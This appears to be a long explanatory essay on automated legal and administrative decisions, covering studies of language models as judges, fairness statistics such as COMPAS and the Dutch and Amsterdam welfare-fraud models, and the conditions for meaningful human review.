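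A program repeats its mistake in every similar case, as Robodebt's did. Suppose that officials and a program each decide 10 per cent of claims wrongly. If the officials' mistakes are scattered, a claimant with irregular earnings who is wrongly refused this month will probably get the right decision next month. But if the program's mistakes come from refusing everyone with irregular earnings, she will be refused every time.

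Scattered errors are also easier to correct on review. A second official who makes independent mistakes would repeat the first official's error in about one case in ten, while a second run of a stable program would nearly always repeat it. Real officials share manuals and training, so their mistakes are not fully independent, but the agency can still use their disagreements to identify unclear rules and hard cases.

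The argument for uniformity assumes that one system treats like cases alike. Fixed rules applied to the same data do this. With a language model, chance may still affect the outcome, through the order of the arguments or the choice of past cases instead of the assignment of the judge. An agency could make repeat answers for the same file perfectly consistent by storing and reusing the model's first answer, but two claimants with nearly identical files could still get different outcomes.

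Uniformity is most useful where the law gives a clear answer and the model's decisions are regularly checked by people who do not rely on it. Without those checks, an error the model repeats may do more harm than the scattered mistakes of officials, because it is more likely to fall on the same people every time. For a close asylum case, an agency could run the model several times, with the documents in a different order each time, and send the file to a second official if the answers differ. This would miss errors that the model makes every time, so the agency would still need to review a random sample of the cases where the answers agreed.

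## Language models tested as judges

A model that gives the same answer every time may still be a poor judge, so researchers have also tested how well models decide legal cases. The simplest test is to write a case with one designated legal outcome and count how often the model reaches it. Another is to compare the model with human judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* did this for sentencing, using two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less than those of 123 retired judges, whose average sentence served as the benchmark. But this benchmark, like agreement with past decisions, includes any mistakes the judges share.

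The two standards can also conflict. If judges follow the law in only half of the cases, a model that always follows it will reach a different result in the other half. For cases without a single demonstrably correct answer, the legal scholar Ori Katz proposes assessing accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness separately, according to Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*.

### A war-crimes appeal

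In *Judge AI* and a follow-up study, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave models cases that other researchers had already given to US federal judges. The experiments test whether a decision-maker is a formalist or a realist. A formalist applies the legal rule whatever the result. Legal realism, a school of thought from the early twentieth century, is the view that policy, morality and the people in the case also influence judges. Some realists add that these influences improve the law.

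Spamann and Klöhn's war-crimes experiment used a real appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supported an army that killed and injured civilians, and the trial court convicted him of aiding its crimes. The question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards those crimes.

Thirty-one federal judges each decided one of four versions of the case. Half received an earlier ruling that no such proof was needed, which favoured upholding the conviction. The others received a ruling that required it, which favoured reversal. The researchers also replaced the general with an invented defendant, either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission or a Serb who publicly ridiculed the tribunal. Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same case to 91 law students.

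Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each version. The trial judgment, at about 164,000 words, was too long for the model, so they gave it summaries of the judgment and the precedent. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the study's differences and regression results.

| Defendant | Precedent favours | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
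| Sympathetic | Reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The defendant's character affected the judges, while the precedent affected the students and GPT-4o. The contrast was greatest when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent favoured conviction. In that condition, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in every run, and most of the judges reversed it.

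GPT-4o was a less strict formalist than this suggests. When the precedent favoured reversal, it still upheld the conviction in 76 per cent of runs. Posner and Saran suspect that it had learned a bias from real appeals, most of which fail. The judges' percentages are also unreliable, because each version had only about eight judges. This may explain the odd result that judges upheld the conviction more often when the precedent favoured reversal.

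Posner and Saran tried several ways of making GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, it mentioned the defendant's remorse but dismissed it as irrelevant. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, it still upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction and added policy arguments for the existing rule. The defendant's character made a significant difference only when the model had to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. Posner and Saran consider this closer to the judges' behaviour, but they report that the model was more likely to endorse the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, which is the opposite of how the judges responded.

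Posner and Saran also repeated the experiment 14 times with other models or settings, and 12 of the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. The models were less consistent in ignoring sympathy. Meta's Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant, as did OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at one setting, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did the opposite at one setting. They suggest that GPT-4o's summaries may have removed the subtle cues about the defendant's character. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

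*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* tested five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5, and found a larger "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to credit victims with better character. A court should therefore test the model it plans to use for sensitivity to sympathy.

### A car accident in two states

Critics objected that a war-crimes appeal is far from a judge's ordinary work. Posner and Saran therefore used a routine dispute in their follow-up study, which a journal accepted in October 2026. In the dispute, a woman is seriously injured in a crash while her friend is driving. A court has valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska does not, so the judge has to decide which state's law applies. In the original experiment, by Klerman and Spamann, 61 federal judges had 50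 minutes to decide.

The design is called 2×2×2 because three features of the case each take two values, which gives eight versions:

- The court sits in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a fixed rule, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, a more open-ended test that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived.
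- The accident happens in Kansas and both people live in Nebraska, or the reverse.
- Either the passenger or the driver is the more sympathetic party, for example a paramedic instead of a drug dealer.

Posner and Saran used the original study's definition of an error, which is any departure from the outcome the experimenters designated as legally correct. GPT-5 made no errors in 200 runs, while the judges reached the designated outcome 52 per cent of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on either. GPT-5 also made no errors when told that it was taking part in an experiment. It could not identify the original study from the case materials, so it had probably not memorised the answers.

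The 52 per cent is an average over very unequal groups, because 48 of the 61 judges received a South Dakota version.

| Court | Accident | Shared home | Designated law | Judges who applied it | GPT-5 runs that applied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
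| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

In Wyoming, 10 of 13 judges (77 per cent) applied the designated law, compared with 22 of 48 (46 per cent) in South Dakota. Posner and Saran acknowledge that the two states differ in what their law prefers as well as in how strict it is. The gap therefore does not establish that judges follow rules more faithfully than standards. A judge who simply liked applying the law of the place of the accident would appear to follow the law in Wyoming but not in South Dakota.

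Some judges may also have wanted to avoid the cap. The designated law required it for 46 per cent of them, but only 31 per cent applied it. The experiment had too few judges to show which explanation is right.

Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the designated outcome in 92 per cent of runs, GPT-4o in 90 per cent, OpenAI's o4-mini in 79 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick in 75 per cent. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 each reached it in 50 per cent. GPT-4.1 scored 50 per cent because it applied the law of the shared home state every time, which was the designated outcome in South Dakota but not in Wyoming.

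### When rules conflict with justice

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) studied the choice between following a rule and doing justice in the particular case, which neither of the experiments above openly asked a model to make. Its six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions, gave short case descriptions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and to laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

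People balanced the legal rules against justice, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide justly. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected people but had little effect on the models. Telling the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid.

These results suggest that the wording of the instruction strongly affects a model's decisions. An agency that told a model to "apply the regulations" would decide in advance how to treat every claimant in unusual hardship, whereas human officials would weigh at least some of those cases individually.

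*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five experiments in which at least some models, like people, considered a rule's purpose as well as its text when judging whether someone had broken it. A model might therefore judge that an ambulance does not defeat the purpose of a ban on vehicles in a park, but still enforce a harsh rule whose purpose is clear.

Models can also differ sharply where the law leaves a choice. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which several models advised a party on whether to break a contract. On the same facts, GPT-5 recommended breach every time, Gemini Pro 71.3 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 per cent of the time. All the models correctly calculated the point at which breach would become profitable. Advising a party is different from judging a dispute, but a court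 that adopted one of these models could also be adopting its tendency to favour or oppose breach.

### Examination papers for judges

In Brazil, candidates for judgeships take competitive written examinations. *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 74 questions from eight of these examinations, held between 2023 and 2025. Fifty-eight questions required legal analysis, and 16 required a complete civil or criminal judgment. In one question, a company disputes a tax debt of R$200,000, and the candidate must rule on each of the parties' arguments without adding any facts.

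Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest, with 6.97 out of 10. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 6.46 and GPT-5.1 scored 6.23. Civil judgments were the hardest task, with an average score of 3.89 across all models, compared with 4.68 for the analysis questions. These scores reveal weaknesses that a choice between Kansas and Nebraska cannot, because a judgment may reach the right outcome but fail to address one of the arguments.

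Four models marked the answers using the examiners' official marking guides. They ranked the 23 candidates almost identically and gave nearly full marks to answers that another model had written using the guides. This shows that they could recognise an answer that covered the listed points, but not that they could detect a subtle legal mistake. Pires and colleagues recommend checking a sample of the marks against human examiners. The scores also do not show how the candidates compare with people who pass the examination.

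### From test scores to fitness for judging

GPT-5's perfect score shows that it would make a better judge than the 61 judges only if the designated answer is right, the test resembles real cases, and the judges who departed from that answer were mistaken.

The designated answer is clearly correct in Wyoming, where the rule applies the law of the place of the accident. Posner and Saran doubt it in South Dakota, where the test lists several connections to consider, including where the injury occurred and where the parties lived. The official commentary says only that the law of the parties' shared home state is "likely" to prevail. One judge who chose Kansas law noted that the car was rented, the accident happened and the passenger was treated in Kansas. If the standard permits that reasoning, both the judge and GPT-5 decided lawfully, and the gap between judges and models is smaller than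 the difference in their scores.

The right answer in the war-crimes case is disputed too. The tribunal's appeal judges acquitted the real general in 2013 because the prosecution had not proved specific direction, but another appeal panel held in 2014 that such proof was unnecessary. The precedents in the experiment were also only persuasive, so a judge could lawfully decline to follow one they disagreed with.

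GPT-5's 200 correct answers concern eight versions of one dispute, so they are good evidence about that dispute but only weak evidence about other legal questions.

The experiments left out much of what trial judges do. In the car accident case, another judge had already established the facts and lawyers for both sides had set out the arguments, so GPT-5's perfect score does not show that it would detect a factual error in a file, such as a payment counted twice.

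Mock-jury experiments come closer to testing how models handle disputed facts. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, Sun, Zappala and colleagues repeated a human-juror experiment with GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of the people. They used sexual assault cases to test the effect of factors such as the defendant's race and social status. According to NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, the models were more consistent than people and more reluctant to convict, but showed the same psychological biases. These cases were also simulated, and a model reading a file cannot notice that a witness should have been asked another question unless something in the file suggests it.

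The tests also put the judges at a disadvantage. They had a time limit and no clerks or colleagues to consult, and nobody's damages depended on the result. They might well be more careful in court.

Posner and Saran used invented cases, which let researchers change one fact at a time and know in advance which outcome to count as correct. Published cases have drawbacks, because their outcomes may be in a model's training data and most disputes never produce a published opinion. But a case written to have one clear answer may be easier than much of what courts decide, so GPT-5's perfect score may be due in good part to how simple the question was.

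### Were the judges wrong to depart from the law?

A realist would say that the judges' departures may have been good judging, because legislators cannot foresee every case and judges keep the law acceptable by softening a rule when it would produce an unjust result. The damages cap, for example, would have left a badly injured woman with a third of what a court thought her injuries were worth. The judges took part in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as unconstitutional, so judges who had avoided it could then claim to have been legally correct.

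The judges' written reasons only partly support this. In South Dakota, 26 judges departed from the designated outcome. Fourteen of them said that the driver and passenger lived in different states, because they looked at where the parties lived by the time of the trial. The test depends on where they lived when the accident happened. The mistake led nine of these judges to award full damages and the other five to apply the cap, so a wish to compensate the victim cannot explain all fourteen mistakes. At least some of the departures were ordinary errors that a good checking tool might catch.

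In Wyoming, both judges who avoided the Kansas cap openly relied on a public policy exception. An appeal court can examine that reason and reject it. In the war-crimes experiment, none of the judges' written reasons mentioned sympathy, although it seems to have affected their decisions. A hidden departure is much harder to defend, because the losing side cannot answer it and a different judge may do the opposite in the next case.

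*Judge AI* also argues that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the experienced judges, because it decided like the law students and few people would want students to replace experienced judges. Posner repeated the argument in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. The argument has two weaknesses. Students lack experience in managing a trial or assessing a witness, but they could still be better than judges at ignoring a defendant's charm. They also reasoned differently from GPT-4o, since 63 per cent of them discussed policy and the model never did.

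The stronger realist concern is how AI could change the law over time. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* distinguishes "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, from "codified justice", and predicts that the use of AI will shift legal values towards codified justice. If models decided every case involving a damages cap, fewer judges would write opinions explaining why the cap is unjust, and higher courts would have less reason to reconsider it. An agency could reduce this risk by sending claims of exceptional hardship to an official, but it would still need to recognise them, which is difficult if the model sorting the claims has instructions to apply the rules strictly.

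### Objections from legal interpretation

Some critics deny that a model can supply the meaning of a legal text at all. They object mainly to using models as evidence of how ordinary people understand a word. In 2024 the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked language models whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He disclosed this, and the answer did not determine the outcome.

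*Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) argues that asking a language model what a legal term means cannot remove the judge's discretion, because someone still has to choose the model, word the question and decide how to use the answer. It also argues that applying a legal term always involves a value judgment, and that crowdsourced meaning lacks democratic legitimacy. Even if most people would call a trampoline "landscaping", a court might still have to decide whether an insurer should bear the cost of an unclear policy.

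In *Generative Misinterpretation*, a Harvard journal article, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) describe two gaps that supporters of using language models to interpret law have to close. The reliability gap is that small changes to a question can reverse the answer. The epistemic gap concerns whether the method measures the right thing. A huge, carefully run survey of breakfast-cereal buyers would not reveal the temperature of the sun, because it would measure opinions about the temperature. Grimmelman and colleagues argue that a model can likewise produce a persuasive legal opinion without reasoning from the legal sources to the conclusion, so good writing does not prove that any legal reasoning took place.

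The perfect scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro weaken the objection about consistency for clear questions, but not for close cases, where answers still vary. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2025) found that models were highly sensitive to the wording of questions and to counterarguments. They conclude that judges who use a model still face substantially the same theoretical choices, including which theory of interpretation to follow.

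The epistemic objection applies less to the car accident experiment than to the trampoline question, because GPT-5 was given the statutes, precedents and arguments and asked to apply them, not to report ordinary usage. A supporter could add, as Olsen and colleagues do for officials, that a decision should be judged by whether the stated reasons justify the outcome. As with machine-written refusals, this argument is less convincing where several outcomes are defensible.

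Even if a model scored perfectly, the objection about legitimacy would remain. Citizens can influence who becomes a judge, by electing judges or the politicians who appoint them, and they can publicly dispute how a judge uses discretion. Posner said in his lecture that in a close case he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". *Judge AI* still allows for models to decide low-stakes disputes under mechanical rules that society accepts, subject to review by human judges.

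Consent can supply some of the authority that a model lacks. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform for resolving disputes, and two companies that agree to use such a service have chosen their decision-maker. A benefit claimant has no such choice, because only one agency can pay her. Legislation would have to authorize a model to decide her claim and specify who is accountable for the result.

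## Calibration and error rates across groups

Mistakes by officials or software can fall mainly on one group of people. An agency could halve its overall error rate and still wrongly suspect a far larger share of its foreign-born claimants than of its other claimants. Detecting this requires calculating error rates for each group separately.

Suppose an agency uses a risk score to choose which benefit claims to investigate, and later learns which claims were incorrect.

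| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims, flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Incorrect claims, not flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Correct claims, flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Correct claims, not flagged | 300 | 720 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Four measures describe how well such a score works:

- A score is calibrated if the risks it gives match what happens, so that of the people given a 30 per cent risk, 30 per cent have the outcome.
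- The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the score flags, which in group A is 200 of 500, or 40 per cent.
- The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the score misses, which in group A is also 200 of 500, or 40 per cent.
- The predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, which in group A is 300 of 500, or 60 per cent.

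Group B has the same predictive value and the same false negative rate, but its false positive rate is only 10 per cent, because the score flags 80 of the 800 people whose claims are correct. If the agency published only the average of 22 per cent for both groups, nobody could tell that a claimant with a correct claim is four times as likely to face an investigation in group A as in group B.

Calibration is a property of the score itself, as *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out, so an agency can check it before choosing a threshold for flagging people. The other three measures depend on the threshold. Calibration is also easy to achieve with a useless score. If the agency gave everyone in group A a risk of 50 per cent and everyone in group B a risk of 20 per cent, and those were the groups' actual rates, the score would be perfectly calibrated even though it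 depended only on a person's group.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, compared the scores of 7,214 defendants with whether they reoffended over the next two years. It counted a new arrest as reoffending and treated any score above 4 out of 10 as a prediction of higher risk. The figures below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

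| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS risk score was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated higher risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a higher-risk rating was correct about equally often for both groups. ProPublica answered that this was the perspective of the judges who used the score, and that a wrongly classified defendant would see it very differently.

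Both sides were describing the same data correctly. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a score cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Her proof rests on an identity, in which *p* is the base rate (the share of the group that has the outcome), PPV is the predictive value, and TPR is the true positive rate, or 1 minus the false negative rate:

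FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The identity follows from counting the people flagged in a group of 1,000. The score correctly flags 1,000 × *p* × TPR people. For each person correctly flagged, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. Dividing the number wrongly flagged by the 1,000 × (1 − *p*) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

With a PPV and TPR of 0.6, as in the two-group example, the product of the last two terms is 0.4. At a base rate of 50 per cent, the first term is 1 and the false positive rate is 40 per cent. At a base rate of 20 per cent, the first term is 0.25 and the false positive rate is 10 per cent. Raising PPV and TPR to 0.9 would cut these false positive rates to 10 and 2.5 per cent. A more accurate score harms far fewer people, but the ratio between the groups' false positive rates stays at four to one.

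The identity also shows how much of the COMPAS gap came from the base rates. If the predictive value and true positive rate in both groups had equalled the score's overall figures (61 and 63 per cent), the false positive rates would have been about 42 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants, a gap of 16 percentage points compared with the 21 that ProPublica found.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan independently proved a similar result for scores without a threshold, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If a score is calibrated, the risks it assigns to a group's members add up to the number of members who have the outcome. If *p* is the group's base rate, *x* the average score of members without the outcome and *y* the average score of those with it, then (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*. Two groups with different base rates can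 have the same *x* and *y* only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which means that the score predicts perfectly.

ProPublica's data contained too many reoffenders. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the overall reoffending rate at 36.2 per cent instead of 45.1. By the identity, this correction would lower the predictive value from 61 to about 52 per cent. It hardly affects the false positive rate, which is calculated only among people who did not reoffend, or the false negative rate, which is calculated only among those who did.

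The proofs show that Northpointe could not have removed the gap in error rates without giving up equal predictive values. They do not show that COMPAS was fair or settle whether a court should use such a score to detain people. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. She also warns that error rates that are equal overall can still be unequal within subgroups, such as people with few earlier offences.

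### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications an official should check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the official could not see what had raised a score. The authority suspended the benefits of people the model selected and treated small mistakes, such as a missing signature, as fraud. It falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers, many of whom had to repay large sums at once. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

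The most detailed figures by group come from *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022), by the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Netherlands' human rights institute. The study analysed data on everyone who received the benefit in 2014 or 2018. In 2014 the risk model selected 2.69 per cent of recipients of foreign origin and 0.33 per cent of those of Dutch origin. By 2018 the shares had fallen to 0.91 and 0.16 per cent.

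The model was only one source of the disparity. In 2014 a team of officials investigating organised fraud selected people of foreign origin about 16 times as often as people of Dutch origin, a wider gap than the model's. Across all forms of checking, the difference remained when the College compared parents of the same sex, parents with similar numbers of children, or parents using the same type of childcare, but the College did not study the causes.

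These are selection rates, so they do not show how often each group was wrongly selected. The label "intent or gross negligence", which barred parents from a repayment plan based on what they could afford, gives a better indication. The tax authority applied it automatically to people whose debt exceeded a set amount. In 2014, 3.25 per cent of recipients of foreign origin and 0.48 per cent of those of Dutch origin had the label. A later sample suggested that about 94 per cent of such labels were wrong. If that error rate was the same in both groups, about 3.1 per cent of recipients of foreign origin and 0.5 per cent of those of Dutch origin were wrongly labelled. These figures are approximate because the College had to search officials' free-text notes for the label.

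The Dutch data protection authority ruled in July 2020 that using nationality in the model was unnecessary and discriminatory (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*). It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million (IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*). By then the tax authority had removed nationality from the model and deleted its records of dual nationality, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The tax authority no longer uses the model.

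Even without error rates, the selection rates led the College voor de Rechten van de Mens to find a presumption of indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination arises when a seemingly neutral practice particularly affects one group. Because of the presumption, the tax authority must prove in each individual complaint that it did not discriminate unlawfully. A parent could hardly have produced the selection rates alone, since her own file would not show how often the authority checked other people.

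### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Removing nationality from a model does not ensure equal treatment, because other inputs may be correlated with it. Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, used 15 inputs and none of them was nationality, ethnicity or sex. The city tested it for bias and gave journalists its code and documents. It also ran their tests on its confidential data and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

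| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not needing investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but worse for Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent of Dutch applicants needed investigation, so the measures conflict as they did in the COMPAS dispute.

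The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the wrongly flagged share of all applicants in each group. An investigator could demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home. Even when these shares are equal, applicants who do not need investigation can be more likely to be flagged in one group than in another. If the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of each group, and 50 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other did not need investigation, their false positive rates would be 20 and 12.5 per cent respectively.

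To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave cases that had needed investigation more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less if not, and did the reverse for cases that had not needed investigation. When the city tested the new version on past applications, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the gap between parents and other applicants grew, as did the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often a flag was wrong.

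The proofs show that the measures cannot all be equal across groups when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, but they do not rule out a more accurate model that narrows several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the result when it calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed.

From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, but the share that found a problem hardly improved. The city shelved the model in November.

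Nobody has fully explained the reversal. The threshold was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients. That would explain why the model flagged too many people but not why the bias changed direction. The City of Amsterdam's entry in the national algorithm register had listed equal treatment among the pilot's advantages, citing the bias analysis. An agency therefore needs to repeat such tests once a system is in live use and update its register entry.

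### What the figures can miss

Recorded outcomes may reflect past enforcement. COMPAS was tested against new arrests, and police do not catch everyone who offends. Suppose half the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest 80 per cent of the reoffenders in the first group and 60 per cent in the second. The recorded base rates are then 40 and 30 per cent. A score calibrated to those records would pass a calibration test while giving the first group a higher risk for the same behaviour.

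Smart Check's training labels came from past investigations, whose outcomes depended partly on caseworkers' judgment. If caseworkers had been too ready to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, both the model and the test of its accuracy could have reflected that bias. Investigating a random sample would not solve this problem unless the investigators applied the same standard to everyone.

Agencies may also lack the data to define the groups. The Dutch government told the lower house of parliament that the benefits office held no information on ethnicity or origin. The College therefore had to infer foreign origin from nationality, dual nationality and date of entry in the population register. Deleting such data prevents officials from misusing them but makes discrimination harder to detect. A statistics office could hold the data separately and return only totals, as Amsterdam did for the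 journalists.

Error rates are less certain for small groups. If an agency finds a false positive rate of 40 per cent among 500 people with correct claims, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. With 20 people, it is about 21 points. In one of ProPublica's analyses, the standard error for Native American defendants was 11 times that for Black defendants. An agency can combine several years of data to get a larger sample, but it should not report that it found no bias when it had too few cases to detect any.

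### What to publish, and who should choose

For each group, an agency should publish the four counts in the table at the start of this section, with the threshold it used and the margins of error. Outsiders can then calculate every error rate discussed here, including unflattering ones. They also need calibration figures for each range of scores, an explanation of how the agency established the true outcomes, and the same counts for the officials the score replaced. All of this should cover live use as well as testing.

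The counts alone are not enough to decide which measure to equalise. In the two-group example, the agency could reduce false positives in group A by setting a higher threshold for that group. It would then investigate some people in group B but not people in group A with the same risk, and it would miss more incorrect claims in group A. Lowering the threshold for group B instead would make the rates more equal, but only by needlessly investigating more people in that group. A statistician can calculate how many people each option would harm, but the choice also depends on what the law permits and on a political judgement about which harms to accept. Developers make that judgement themselves if they optimise one measure without consulting anyone.

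Dutch equality law already limits the choice, and even a calibrated score could be unlawful. A paper from the Tweede Kamer's 2024–2025 session describes the College's stricter test for risk profiles. The first step is to determine whether people of a particular origin or nationality are checked more often or more strictly. If they are, the agency may use the profile only under strict conditions. In checks on rule-breaking, the agency cannot justify a profile that directly uses race or profiling that is fully automated.

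In May 2026 the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism went further and urged the government to stop large-scale data-driven profiling for fraud and crime, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). Chouldechova had argued for keeping risk scores because they tend to be more accurate than professional judgment and people may be biased too. Amsterdam's results support only her point about human bias. Smart Check was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, but the caseworkers had also wrongly investigated women more often than men.

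## What makes a human the decision-maker

Amsterdam's Smart Check selected welfare applications for investigation but never refused one itself. A caseworker decided what to do about each selected application. Many agencies defend their software on the ground that a person makes the final decision. The strength of this defence depends on what that person does, since an official who approves whatever the program recommends adds little to the decision.

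### Why require a human at all

The obvious reason for having a human decide is that a person may catch the program's mistakes. Experiments can test whether people do catch them, and if they don't, this would no longer be a good reason. Other reasons for wanting a human would still hold even if the program made fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced.

One reason to have a human decision-maker is accountability. Somebody has to explain a decision, defend it in court and bear the consequences if it was wrong. An agency cannot discipline a program, nor can voters remove it from office. However, accountability does not require a person to decide every case. Software calculated the debts in Australia's Robodebt scheme, but ministers still had to answer for the scheme before a Royal Commission.

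Discretionary decisions require more human involvement. The law often leaves room for circumstances that nobody foresaw, such as a claimant missing a deadline because she was in hospital. Someone has to look at her file to notice this, and a minister who approved the program years earlier cannot have done so.

The last reason is that people want another person to hear them. An asylum seeker who describes her torture has an interest in someone taking in what she says, whatever the outcome. An official who skims her interview has not heard her either, which is a reason to want better officials. The wish to be heard matters much less when a camera has measured a car's speed, and few drivers would want to wait a month for an official to review the photograph.

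### The conditions

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of British MPs and peers, called for an AI Bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's finding that the "mere presence" of a human does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee wants a reviewer who is informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the software. Crick, who advises a British government department on science but writes in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs real permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

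These demands, and the requirement that the person act before the decision takes effect, can be set out as six conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to change the outcome | A clerk can only forward objections to a manager |
| Competence | Knowledge of the law and of what the output means | An official takes a fraud score of 70 for a 70 per cent chance of fraud |
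| Information | Access to the facts other than through the software | The screen shows a score but not the claimant's file |
| Time | Long enough to consider this case | A daily quota leaves two minutes for a 50-page transcript |
| Willingness to differ | Readiness to reject the output when the file calls for it | Managers question every departure from the recommendation |
| Timing | Action before the decision takes effect | An official looks at the case after the payments have stopped |

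An official needs authority, competence and information to be the decision-maker. Without authority she is an adviser, and if she has authority but lacks competence or information, she can change the outcome but has no way of knowing when she should. She needs to know what the model's output measures and how often it is wrong, but she does not need to understand how the model computes it.

To be the decision-maker, a human must also act before the decision takes effect. An official who corrects a program's refusal three months later provides a remedy, but the program made the original decision, and the claimant lived without the money in the meantime.

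Time has no fixed minimum. It matters because an official needs it to use the information, and an easy case takes very little.

Willingness to differ is the hardest condition to judge. It means that the official would reject a recommendation if it were wrong, which nobody can tell from a single case. She can meet this condition without ever disagreeing, because someone who agrees with a hundred correct recommendations may have considered every one of them.

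### A necessary link or a supervisor

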